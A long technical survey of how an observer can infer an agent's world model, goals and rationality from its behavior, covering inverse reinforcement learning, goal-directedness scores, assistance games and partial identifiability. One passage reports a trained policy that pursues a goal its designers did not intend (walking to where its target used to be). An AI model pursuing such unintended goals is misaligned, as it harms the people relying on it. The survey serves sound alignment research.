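Some of an AI's beliefs are hard to infer from its behavior, even in the environment where it trained. Suppose an AI's decisions give members of some group an average utility of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Bellot and colleagues show that the AI could believe that belonging to another group would have changed these people's average utility by anything from −0.7 to +0.3. The possible range always includes no change, so behavior can never prove that the AI considers its decisions unfair in this sense.

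### When behavior reveals the world model

Other theorems seem to imply the opposite. According to *Robust agents learn causal world models*, an observer can reconstruct an agent's causal model from its choices if the agent chooses optimally under a large enough set of changes to its environment. The proof mixes these changes in different proportions to find the mixture at which the agent's choice switches.

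For example, suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for correctly guessing whether a room is warm. An observer tells it that she will turn on the lamp and, with probability q, open the windows, which always makes the room cold. If the agent thinks a lit room with closed windows is warm with probability p, it will guess "warm" as long as (1 − q)p is above one half. If it switches to "cold" at q = 0.375, then p is 0.5/0.625, or 0.8. The observer can repeat the experiment with the lamp forced off. If the agent switches at the same point, it doesn't believe that lamps heat rooms.

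With enough mixtures of this kind, the observer can recover the graph and the probabilities for all variables that influence the agent's utility, except in a few finely tuned cases. If the agent's choices are slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the recovered probabilities are proportionally small, though the observer may miss weak causal links. The theorem assumes that the observer knows the utility function, that the agent knows what has changed, and that the agent's decision doesn't influence its utility through the environment.

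Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the goal instead of the environment. The observer gives the agent instructions that amount to bets. Suppose a step on a slippery floor ends at X with an unknown probability. The agent succeeds if it either begins with action a and then lands at X at most r times in 100 attempts, or begins with action b and then lands at X more than r times. A competent agent's first action shows which result is more likely. If it switches from b to a when r reaches 80, the probability of landing at X is about 0.8.

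The accuracy depends on the depth of the goals, meaning the number of subgoals that the agent has to achieve in sequence. For goals of depth n, the error in the estimate of a probability P is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where δ is the agent's failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If P is 0.8 and n is 101, the error is at most 0.057 for an optimal agent and 0.08 for one that succeeds half as often. An outcome with a probability of one in a thousand has an error bound of 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself, so the agent may not have learned that the outcome can happen at all.

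An agent that pursues only immediate results does not need to know how likely each action is to lead to each possible next state. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer cannot usefully narrow down these transition probabilities from the agent's behavior, even if the agent acts optimally on goals that must be met right after its first action.

In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error in the recovered probabilities still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random or can't see the whole state. For agents that randomize, the result requires a failure rate below one half.

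These theorems are compatible with the limits that Bellot and colleagues prove, because the theorems assume much more evidence. The observer has watched the medical AI only in its training environment, which the AI predicts correctly. To recover the AI's world model, the observer would need to know the AI's choices under many changes to that environment, including what it does for patients on the blood-pressure drug, which is what the observer wanted to predict.

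The theorems can still help an observer who has good reason to think that the AI treats such patients well. The observer can find out which treatment works better for these patients and predict that the AI will choose it. Any remaining uncertainty is about medicine instead of the AI's beliefs. But this depends on the AI being competent in the new situation. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if an agent isn't competent at a set of goals, someone can construct a false world model in which the same policy would be competent. An observer who assumes the agent is competent could mistake that model for the real environment.

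An agent's competence at some tasks may be enough for an observer to recover part of its world model. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) shows that an agent that plans well across a range of tasks encodes an accurate model of the actions those tasks involve.

Richens and colleagues also point out that an agent needs more knowledge to cope with changed environments than to achieve many goals in one environment. To reach any combination of light and warmth, the agent only needs to know how likely each combination is after each action. It needs to know whether light causes warmth or the reverse only when someone changes how the building works, as in the example of the newly installed switches.

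Inferring the environment from behavior requires knowing the agent's goals, just as inferring goals with inverse reinforcement learning requires knowing the environment. For example, an agent that turns on the lamps may like warmth and believe that lamps heat rooms, or it may like light. Richens and colleagues' method recovers the true environment, which may differ from what the agent believes. They show that the method recovers the agent's own world model instead if we assume that the agent is competent according to that model.

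### How well a candidate goal predicts behavior

An observer who can't identify an agent's goal may still want to know how well a particular goal explains its behavior. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score for this called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

To test a utility function, they take the most random policy that achieves each possible level of average utility. In the decision problems in this reference, these are softmax policies with different values of β. They pick the one that best predicts the agent's actions and compare it with guessing at random:

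$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_{\beta}(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \tfrac{1}{k}\right)\right]$$

Here π is the observed policy, π_β is the softmax policy for the utility function being tested, and k is the number of actions.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The softmax policy that best predicts its choices also goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, with an average log probability of −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, and one that ignores the cheese scores 0. The score measures evidence, so if the 80% mouse makes ten independent choices, the whole sequence is typically about seven times as probable under the goal of getting cheese as under random choice.

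MacDermott and colleagues also define the score for a set of variables, so an observer can test a goal structure without specifying a utility function. Variables the agent can't influence always score zero, because no preference about them can explain its choices.

But MEG can't distinguish goals that predict the same behavior. In the original CoinRun levels, a utility function for reaching the coin and one for reaching the far right would get the same score, because the coin was always at the far right. The same is true of the 243 structures that fit an agent with five valued attributes. The scores differ only once someone separates the variables, so the observer still has to choose environments that do this.

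MEG also gives a goal and its opposite the same score. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, because a negative β predicts its choices perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues note that making the score negative for any agent that does worse than chance could fix this.

Scores from problems of different sizes aren't directly comparable either. The maximum score is the natural logarithm of the number of actions, summed over all decisions. It is 0.69 for one choice between two directions, 1.39 for one choice among four, and 6.9 for ten choices between two. An agent with more options can therefore get a higher score even if it pursues its goal less consistently.

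A high score shows that some goal predicts the agent's behavior, but that goal may not be the one the designers intended. Langosco and colleagues applied a related test in a small grid. It estimates the probability that a policy is a goal-seeking agent rather than a simple device that reacts to whatever square is in front of it. One policy kept walking to where its target had been during training. It scored 99.99%, the same as a policy that found the target wherever it was. A policy that had memorized a route and moved at random elsewhere scored 7%.

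If the observer doesn't know the utility function, MEG takes the best score over a class of candidates, so the result depends on how broad the class is. If the class includes every reward on states and actions, any softmax agent's policy is perfectly explained by the log-policy reward, which favors whatever the agent already tends to do. The score then measures how far the agent's choices are from random. A mouse that turned left at every junction, wherever the cheese was, would get the highest possible score.

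## When the agent's rationality or perceived options are unknown

A mouse that turns left at every junction may want whatever lies to the left. It may also want to avoid those places but be very bad at it, or it may turn left without wanting anything. Most of the results so far rule out the last two explanations by assuming a behavioral model, such as optimal or softmax choice. An observer who doesn't know how well the agent pursues its goals can't rule them out. Without a behavioral model, the share of goals that remain possible stays at 100% however many options the agent has, which makes it the most useful measure here.

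### Every goal fits every behavior

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function fit an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

Some planner links any reward function to any policy, since a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π. Three simple pairs fit every policy. For a diner who always orders soup instead of salad, they are:

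| Agent | How it chooses | Reward for soup | Reward for salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-rational | Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Without a goal | Orders soup whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

More plausible explanations also have opposites that fit the behavior equally well. If a planner p and a reward function R fit the behavior, so do −R and a planner that reverses the sign of any reward function before applying p. Behavior alone therefore can't distinguish an agent that tries to help but makes mistakes from one that wants to harm but plans for the opposite of what it wants and makes the same mistakes.

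A planner assigns a policy to each goal, so with G possible goals and N possible policies, there are N^G planners. The observed policy fits one in N pairs of planner and goal, or about one in a million with 10 states and 4 actions. A larger option space increases N, so the policy rules out a larger share of the pairs. But every goal keeps the same number of planners, N^(G−1), so if all pairs were equally likely beforehand, all goals are still equally likely. If the observer knew that the agent was optimal, the same policy would on average leave only about one goal in a million.

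Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help either, since π can cover every situation the agent could face. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever someone does on the agent's behalf, the loss is at least half that of the worst possible mistake under some goal that fits the agent's behavior. Tossing a coin to choose between soup and salad for the diner achieves this minimum.

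### Why the simplest explanation can be wrong

The anti-rational diner seems contrived, so an observer might hope to rule out such agents by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function.

Suppose the shortest program for the policy has a million characters. For any pair that fits, running the planner on the reward function produces the policy. If the instructions for doing this take 100 characters, no fitting pair can be shorter than 999,900 characters. We can also build each of the three pairs in the table by adding a few instructions to the policy. If these also take 100 characters, each pair needs at most 1,000,100, so all three are almost as simple as any explanation can be. Reversing the signs of both a planner and its goal also adds only a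 few characters, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a reasonable goal from its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the reasonable explanation is considerably more complex than the three simple ones. It would have to specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so any division into goals and mistakes contains information that the behavior doesn't. The conjecture is unproven. But even if it is false, the reasonable explanation is at best about as simple as the other three, so choosing the simplest explanation would not single it out.

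The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in some language the right explanation is a single character. But choosing that language requires already knowing the right explanation. Counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the agent without a goal, because that explanation takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the goal to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would allow mixtures, such as an agent that is rational in some situations and has no goal in the others.

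### Assumptions and evidence from outside behavior

People constantly infer each other's goals, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. Suppose a quiz contestant loses money by guessing the millionth digit of π wrong. Almost everyone will assume that the question was too hard, not that she wanted to lose. They are relying on the assumption that people make more mistakes on hard questions, and her answer provides no evidence for that assumption.

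An observer might instead learn a person's biases from tasks where the goal is clear, then use them to interpret her behavior elsewhere. If a chess player wants to win, her blunders show how she falls short of that goal. But to use those blunders to infer what she wants from a career, the observer has to assume that she makes similar mistakes when choosing one. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn the behavioral model and the reward function in separate steps, and concluded that this approach has significant practical difficulties.

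Evidence from inside the agent can be more useful than its behavior. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a very strong poker hand, but Bob is playing as if his is even stronger. She calls his bet. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. If Alice were a computer program, her code could show which goal she had. The program for winning money would calculate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half. The program for flattering Bob would estimate that chance from his behavior and call if it was below one half.

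This works only if the parts of the program represent what they appear to represent, which is much harder to establish for a brain than for code with labeled variables. It could still reveal a goal that is hidden in the simplicity argument. If the shortest program for a policy plans toward a goal, the program for the agent "without a goal" contains the same calculation, labeled as part of the planner.

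### Which modeling errors are harmless

No behavioral model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters which errors an observer can afford. Skalse and Abate answer this for several models. The table gives their results for a softmax agent that plans as if it will act perfectly later:

| Error in the observer's model | Is the best policy still right? | Is the ranking of policies still right? |
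|---|---|---|
| Wrong β, with the true β the same in every state | Yes | Yes |
| True β differs between states | Yes | Not always |
| Wrong transition probabilities | Not always | Not always |
| Wrong discount factor | Not always | Not always |

If β is constant, assuming the wrong value only multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same positive number. If β varies, assuming a constant value multiplies different rewards by different numbers. Suppose an agent is careful in the morning, with β = 2, and careless in the evening, with β = 1. Choosing the better option is worth 1 to it in the morning and 1.5 in the evening. It does so 88% of the time in the morning and 82% in the evening. An observer who assumes that β is always 1 will identify the better option in both cases, but will think that the morning choice matters more.

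The optimality model assumes that the agent takes exactly the optimal actions. If this assumption is at all wrong, the inferred goal will sometimes have different optimal actions from the true one.

An observer who assumes the wrong discount factor can mistake impatience for preference. Suppose a softmax agent with β = 1 values eating cake now at 6 and feeling fit one step later at 10. With γ = 0.5, feeling fit is worth 5 at the time of the choice, so the agent eats the cake 73% of the time. An observer who knows the value of feeling fit but assumes γ = 0.9 will conclude that the cake is worth 10. An assistant that plans with γ = 0.9 should choose fitness under the true rewards, by 9 to 6, but it will choose cake under the inferred rewards, by 10 to 9. Skalse and Abate cite extensive evidence that people discount hyperbolically, which means they are more impatient over short delays than over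 long ones. No single discount factor correctly describes someone who discounts this way.

Skalse and Abate prove that an error in the transition probabilities or the discount factor, however small, can leave the inferred goal at a STARC distance of about 0.5 from the true one, which is half the maximum. This follows from the transfer theorems. If the assumed environment differs from the real one, any environment where someone uses the inferred goal must differ from at least one of the two. Either the agent's behavior or the observer's model therefore fails to separate some goals that are nearly opposite in that environment.

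These are worst cases, like the transfer theorems. Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues, in experiments with a range of psychological models, found large errors in the inferred rewards that shrank as the behavioral model improved.

### Options the agent never considered

The observer can also be wrong about which options the agent perceives. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts with flashy packaging because she doesn't notice a cheaper, larger pack beside it. A robot that assumes she compared the two packs infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

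More data makes this worse. Suppose the robot uses a softmax model with β = 1 and starts out thinking it equally likely that she values the cheap pack at 1 more than the expensive one or at 1 less. Each purchase multiplies the odds in favor of the wrong hypothesis by 2.7, so after ten purchases they are more than 22,000 to 1. A robot that knew she had seen only one pack would have learned nothing from her purchases.

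An agent is less likely to have considered every option when the menu is longer. If a shopper notices 5 randomly placed items on a shelf of 50 and takes the best of them, she has a 10% chance of picking her favorite item on the shelf. With 500 items, the chance is 1%. But in both cases, her pick has a five in six chance of being better than any given item she overlooked. An observer can therefore still infer fairly reliably that she prefers her pick to a particular other item, but has little basis for concluding that it is her favorite.

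Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in four simulated grids with patches of lava. A person picked her best option from one menu of routes, and a robot inferred her goal from that choice while assuming she had a different menu. Regret is how much less reward the robot earned than a robot that knew the real menu. "Best route" means the best on either menu.

| Robot's assumed menu | Could the person choose the best route? | Average regret |
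|---|---|---|
| Too small | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too large | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some routes missing, others added | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too large | No | 0.23 |
| Some routes missing, others added | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors were harmless. The first two rows cancel out exactly, because swapping the real and assumed menus turns one kind of error into the other, as long as the person would pick the same route from both. The worst case in the last row had a regret of 24.7.

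The robot infers the exact opposite of the person's preferences when she picks what would be the worst of the options it assumes she had. In one case, she had only two routes, both of which crossed a lot of lava, and she took the slightly better one. The robot assumed she had chosen that route over several shorter ones with less lava, so it inferred that she preferred longer routes with more lava.

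Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should assume the person has many options, because a larger set is more likely to include something worse than her choice. This reduces the risk of a complete reversal, but the peanut example shows that assuming too many options can also mislead. A robot that assumes too few may discover its error when the person picks something it thought impossible, but no choice she makes will reveal that she overlooked an option the robot assumed she had considered.

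### Near-duplicate options

Even an observer who knows what the agent can do has to decide what counts as a separate option. If an agent equally likes a route to the left of an obstacle and a route to the right, the softmax model predicts that it will go left half the time. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues point out in *LESS is More* (2020) that adding two nearly identical routes on the right reduces this prediction to 1/4. By the same formula, adding nine reduces it to 1/11.

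In an online experiment, 47.5% of people went left when there was one route on each side. Other participants had one route on the left and three on the right, and 41% of them went left. The softmax model predicted 23%. Bobu and colleagues propose a model called LESS, which predicted 47.5%. It divides the softmax weight of each option o by its total similarity to all the options:

$$P(o) \propto \frac{\exp(R(o))}{\sum_{o'} \text{sim}(o,o')}$$

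Ten identical routes each get a tenth of the usual weight, so together they count as one. The result differed significantly from the softmax prediction but not from the LESS prediction, although only 37 people saw the four routes.

The same mistake distorts inferred goals. Suppose someone is indifferent between left and right, goes left half the time, and otherwise picks at random among ten similar routes on the right, so that each of those gets 5% of the trips. A softmax observer with β = 1 concludes that the left route is worth 2.3 more than any other, because the natural logarithm of 50/5 is 2.3. With a hundred similar routes, the imaginary preference doubles to 4.6.

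Duplicates can also affect earlier choices in the model. Cao and colleagues' softmax agent values entropy, so it prefers to have more actions to choose from. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, it would choose a room with ten identical chairs over an otherwise identical room with one chair 89% of the time. An agent that plans as if it will act perfectly later would be indifferent between the rooms.

The LESS model is not always the better choice. In simulations, LESS and the softmax model each inferred goals more accurately than the other when choices followed its own rule. Bobu and colleagues also asked 12 people to guide a robot arm, then repeated the inference with different random samples of the movements the participants could have made. In one task, LESS gave more consistent results with samples of 100 movements or fewer when the robot learned from one person at a time. The softmax model was more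 consistent when the robot learned from all 12 together. LESS also needs a measure of similarity, so the observer must still know which differences the agent notices.

### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

A homeowner buys fire insurance whenever it costs less than 2. She may think that a fire has a 2% chance of happening and would cost her 100, or that it has a 20% chance and would cost her 10. The expected loss is 2 either way, so an observer can't tell from her purchases which she believes. If the real chance is 2% and the observer assumes she knows it, the observer will infer that a fire would cost her 100, which is ten times too high if she actually believes the chance is 20%.

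Rawat and Rust point out that an agent's rewards, beliefs and discount factor together contain many more unknowns than its policy can determine. With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward on states and actions has 40 numbers, beliefs about transitions have 360 independent probabilities, and the discount factor adds one more. The policy has only 30 independent probabilities, so at least 371 dimensions remain undetermined. With 20 states and the same 4 actions, at least 1,541 do. If the observer knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the noise, only 10 dimensions remain undetermined with 10 states, and 20 with 20 states.

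Economists often close most of this gap by assuming that people's beliefs are accurate. Another way is to study situations where the goal is obvious. Rawat and Rust describe research that recovered professional tennis players' beliefs about how serve direction affects their chance of winning a game. The researchers could treat the reward as 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, but they also had to restrict the form of the beliefs.

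In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) infer preferences together with flaws in decision-making, while holding beliefs fixed. They had three language models play games about shared resources with a scripted partner, and told each model the partner's rule in advance. A model that contributes little may care little about its partner, discount later benefits or fail to plan for them. The method therefore estimates the weights a model puts on its own money, its partner's money, equality and the environment, along with five features of how it chooses. These are its precision, its discount factor, how often it looks only one step ahead, its tendency to repeat itself and how often it picks at random.

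The design helps separate these explanations. The games last one to five rounds, and a one-round game has no future to discount or plan for. Running the same scenario ten times also shows how much a model's choices vary under identical conditions.

The joint estimates predicted new choices better than simpler versions, including one that assumed optimal planning, and estimates from one game helped predict choices in the others. This is evidence that the method captures something stable about how the models choose. It doesn't show that the method separates preferences from flaws correctly, because Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror image would predict every choice equally well. Abels and colleagues exclude the mirror image by requiring precision and the weights on money and the environment to be zero or greater. These are sensible normative assumptions, but they don't come from the models'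 choices.

### Learning from demonstrators who make mistakes

An observer may know roughly how good an agent is without knowing what kind of mistakes it makes. Kim and colleagues study several demonstrators who share a goal but need not be optimal. Each has a declared limit ε on how far its results can fall short of the best possible. A reward function stays in the consistent set only if every demonstrator is within its limit under that function.

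Suppose couriers choose between routes A and B, whose rewards are non-negative and sum to one. The first courier takes A 60% of the time and earns, on average, at most 0.4 less than the best possible courier. If B were better than A by g, this courier would lose 0.6g on average, so g can be at most 2/3. The second courier takes A 90% of the time and earns at most 0.1 less than the best possible courier, which lowers the limit on g to 1/9. If all differences between the routes were equally likely beforehand, observing the first courier would leave 83% of them possible, and observing the second would leave 56%. Observing a courier who always took A and was known to be optimal would leave 50%.

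Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set. Kim and colleagues prove that the set must shrink if the new demonstrator spends enough time on state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators haven't tried and performs close enough to optimally. If earlier demonstrators have tried 20 pairs and the new one spends 10% of its time on others, it is sufficient for its shortfall from optimal performance to be limited to less than 0.1/20, or 0.005. This threshold is so low partly because the rewards sum to one.

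The observer can get close to the right set even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, as long as, for every badly wrong goal, some demonstrator would do worse under that goal than its limit allows. Softmax methods can fail on the same data because they tend to give high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, even if it is a mistake. Kim and colleagues construct examples where their own error bound becomes arbitrarily small while the error of softmax methods stays constant.

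All of this depends on the observer not setting too strict a limit on how much worse than the best a courier can do. Suppose A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, but a third courier takes B 90% of the time out of habit. If the observer wrongly believes that this courier does at most 0.1 worse than the best, the observer will conclude that A is better than B by at most 1/9. Combined with the behavior of the other two couriers, this leaves only 11% of the possible goals and rules out the true one.

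## Learning human values from behavior

An AI system that acts on someone's behalf usually has to act while several goals still fit the evidence, because the evidence may never narrow them to one. How bad a wrong guess could be then matters more than how many goals remain or what share of all goals they make up.

A wrong guess about a person's goals does no harm if the system only has to help the person do what they already do. Suppose Dana walks to the bakery on 88% of mornings and otherwise stays home. She may go for the bread, the exercise or the company. An assistant that only has to put out her shoes doesn't need to know which reason is right.

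Now suppose the assistant can arrange a daily bread delivery, a car to a market across town or a place in a walking club, none of which she has had before. It must choose one of these outright or leave her routine alone. The table shows how much better each option is for her than staying home. The new options cost money, which subtracts 3 from their value under every goal.

| Option | If she wants bread | If she wants exercise | If she wants company | Average | Lowest |
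|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her routine alone | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2.3 | 1 |
| Bread delivery | 12 | −3 | −3 | 2 | −3 |
| Car to the market | 9 | −3 | 6 | 4 | −3 |
| Walking club | −3 | 8 | 3 | 2.7 | −3 |

If the assistant doesn't know β, all three goals fit Dana's behavior exactly. A softmax agent walks 88% of the time if walking is worth 4 and β is 0.5, if it is worth 2 and β is 1, or if it is worth 1 and β is 2.

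### Choosing one goal by a rule

The maximum-margin rule picks bread as Dana's goal, because walking then beats staying home by 4, a wider margin than under either of the other goals. The assistant therefore orders the delivery, although a wide margin is no evidence that Dana cares about bread. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, call the rule a heuristic that researchers justify mainly for imitation.

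Maximum-entropy methods find the most random behavior that matches the observed averages. In a simple choice like Dana's, this gives the softmax formula with β set to 1. Walking must then be worth 2, so the rule picks exercise and the assistant signs her up for the walking club. The rule adds as few assumptions about her behavior as possible, but fixing β is still an assumption, and here it decides the outcome. If several goals fit equally well even with β fixed, the method provides no basis for choosing among them. Lazzati and Metelli therefore class such methods as "best-case", meaning that they work if the goal they happen to return is the right one.

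### Averaging over the goals that fit

If all three goals are equally likely, the car to the market has the highest average value. The assistant doesn't have to evaluate each option under every goal to find this out. The value of a policy is linear in the reward, so its average value over many reward functions equals its value under the average reward function:

$$\mathbb{E}_R\left[V_R^{\pi}\right] = V_{\mathbb{E}[R]}^{\pi}$$

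The average depends on how the goals are scaled against each other, and Dana's walks don't show which scale is right. If we multiply all the values under the bread goal by 4, that goal still fits her behavior, with a smaller β. But the delivery now averages 14 and the car 13, so the assistant switches to the delivery.

The average also depends on the prior probability the learner assigns to each goal, and no prior is obviously neutral. Lazzati and Metelli prove that treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely can favor some policies over others. In the earlier two-state environment, for example, almost no reward functions lead a very patient agent to always stay put. Lazzati and Metelli instead limit the size of the values and of the gaps between actions, which gives every deterministic policy the same share of reward functions. The resulting prior is neutral about behavior in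 the old environment, but not necessarily in a new one.

Their average reward function, which they call the reward centroid, has a very simple form. In the earlier recipe for an optimal agent's consistent set, the state values ψ are as likely to be positive as negative, so they average to zero. The gaps for the actions that the agent passes up all have the same average. After rescaling, the centroid in the states that the agent visits is

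$$R(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent takes } a \text{ in } s \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For a softmax agent that plans for its own randomness, the centroid is the log-policy reward, log π(a|s). This reward depends only on the agent's behavior, because the centroid averages over everything the behavior doesn't reveal. An agent with this reward would only want to keep acting as it already does.

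This is harmless in the original environment, because the best policy under the centroid is also best under the true reward, but it can cause errors when the environment changes. In one simulation, an expert moved right across a grid for a few steps and then stopped. Lazzati and Metelli then reversed the controls, so that the action for moving right moved the agent left. The policy based on the centroid largely repeated the expert's actions, which would be correct if the expert liked the action itself but wrong if it wanted to reach a square on the right. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that earlier researchers had found the log-policy reward unreliable in new environments, but defend it as the choice that minimizes average error when nothing more is known.

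### Acting for the worst case

A cautious assistant would leave Dana's routine alone, since that is the only option that is better than staying home under every goal.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead measure an option's worst case by the most it could lose compared with the best option for the true goal, and they choose the option for which this loss is smallest. Leaving Dana's routine alone loses 8 if she wants bread, 6 if she wants exercise and 5 if she wants company. The delivery and the car could each lose 11, and the walking club 15, so this rule also keeps her routine. They call the remaining worst-case loss, 8, the uninformativeness of the evidence for this decision. If a loss of 8 is more than Dana can accept, the assistant needs more evidence, whatever rule it uses.

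The two worst-case rules can disagree once the assistant has more options. Suppose it can also send her on a long baking holiday, worth 40 if she wants bread and −10 otherwise. Leaving her routine alone could now lose 36, because she would miss the holiday, while sending her could lose only 18. A rule that minimizes the largest loss therefore selects the holiday, but a rule that maximizes the lowest value still leaves her routine alone. Adding one extreme option can thus lead an assistant to take a large gamble under a rule that seems cautious.

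Always protecting against the lowest value can make a system too cautious. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) give the example of a car that never merges onto a busy highway. They argue that the right amount of caution depends on the stakes. A self-driving car should treat an unknown object on the road as a hazard, but a vacuuming robot doesn't need to worry much about an unfamiliar floor pattern.

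Their method maximizes a weighted sum of an option's average value and its average over the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. With three equally likely goals, we can use the worst third, which is each option's lowest value in the table. If w is the weight on the overall average, the car scores 4w − 3(1 − w) and Dana's routine scores 2.3w + (1 − w). The assistant orders the car only if w is above about 71%. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous states and actions. Users can choose how cautious to be by setting w, but the result still depends on each goal's scale and how likely it was beforehand.

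### Keeping the question open

The assistant could also ask Dana which goal she has. If she told it, the expected result would rise from 4 to 8.7, the average of 12, 8 and 6. A single yes-or-no question about whether she mainly goes for the bread would raise the expected result to 7.7. The assistant would order the delivery after a yes and choose the walking club after a no.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced a version of the assistance game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. The robot keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards. Both do better if the robot knows more about the reward, so the robot has a reason to learn and the human has a reason to teach.

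In their example, the reward is θ for each paperclip and 1 − θ for each staple, and the robot initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot can then make 90 of one item or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, a human who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers only that θ is below 0.5, acts on the average of 0.25 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, her items are worth 1, which is 0.02 less, but the robot infers that she values both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

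When the human and the robot both play optimally, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that treats her choice as ordinary optimal behavior would conclude that θ is exactly 0.5. Teaching therefore makes her behavior more informative, but only if the robot knows that she is teaching.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated grid, where the robot inferred rewards from one demonstration. An expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. A teaching demonstration visited both good areas. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot's losses were smaller after teaching demonstrations than after expert ones, whether the reward had 3 or 10 features.

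Once the human can no longer act or answer, the robot's best policy is to maximize the average reward under its current beliefs. An assistance game therefore postpones the problem of averaging and may reduce it, but the robot still can't learn a goal that its beliefs exclude. If the robot gained the ability to make rubber bands, θ would contain no information about their value.

Larger sets of goals also make planning harder. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes exact planning as still too slow to use while the robot is acting. It solves a class of games in which one step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. For repeated games, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms that approach at least 63% of the best achievable result. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage, under a standard assumption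 about computation.

When a robot learns from several people, there may be no single goal to learn. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) point out that people with conflicting goals may have reason to mislead the robot, for example by exaggerating what they want. The researchers study whether people are less tempted to do this when it means living with worse choices during the demonstration.

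### What each kind of evidence leaves undetermined

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out what would remain unknown about a reward with unlimited evidence of each kind. A useful way to compare the kinds of evidence is by how many free dimensions each leaves in the reward. The counts below follow from their theorems for a reward on transitions with 10 states and 4 actions, which consists of 400 numbers. They hold if every transition is possible, there is one starting state, and the observer knows β wherever choices are noisy.

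| Evidence | What stays undetermined | Free dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations | Sizes of gaps, potential shaping, successor redistribution | 400 |
| Softmax demonstrations | Potential shaping, successor redistribution | 370 |
| Stated preferences between gambles over whole trajectories | Potential shaping, scale | 11 |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping | 10 |
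| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments of any length | Nothing | 0 |

Comparisons do much better because the person judges what actually happened. An agent that accepts a gamble between X and Y reveals only the gamble's average value. If a person compares one trajectory that ends at X with another that ends at Y, her choice reveals which result she prefers, and the noise in her repeated choices reveals how strongly she prefers it.

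An observer learns less from someone who never makes mistakes. If she always picks the better trajectory, her choices show how she ranks the trajectories but not how much more she values one than another. Knowing that she prefers A to B and B to C doesn't show whether she would take B for certain over an even chance of A or C. Skalse and colleagues note that if outcomes are uncertain, error-free comparisons may therefore not determine the best policy even in the same environment. The advantage of noisy comparisons depends heavily on the assumed form of the noise and on asking about the same pair many times.

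A correction is a kind of comparison. Someone who pushes a robot's arm away from a laptop shows that she prefers the new path to the old one. Without a model of the noise in her choices, this gives only an inequality between the rewards of the two paths, and the new path may still be far from her favorite. Corrections have the advantage of occurring where the robot's behavior differs from what she wants.

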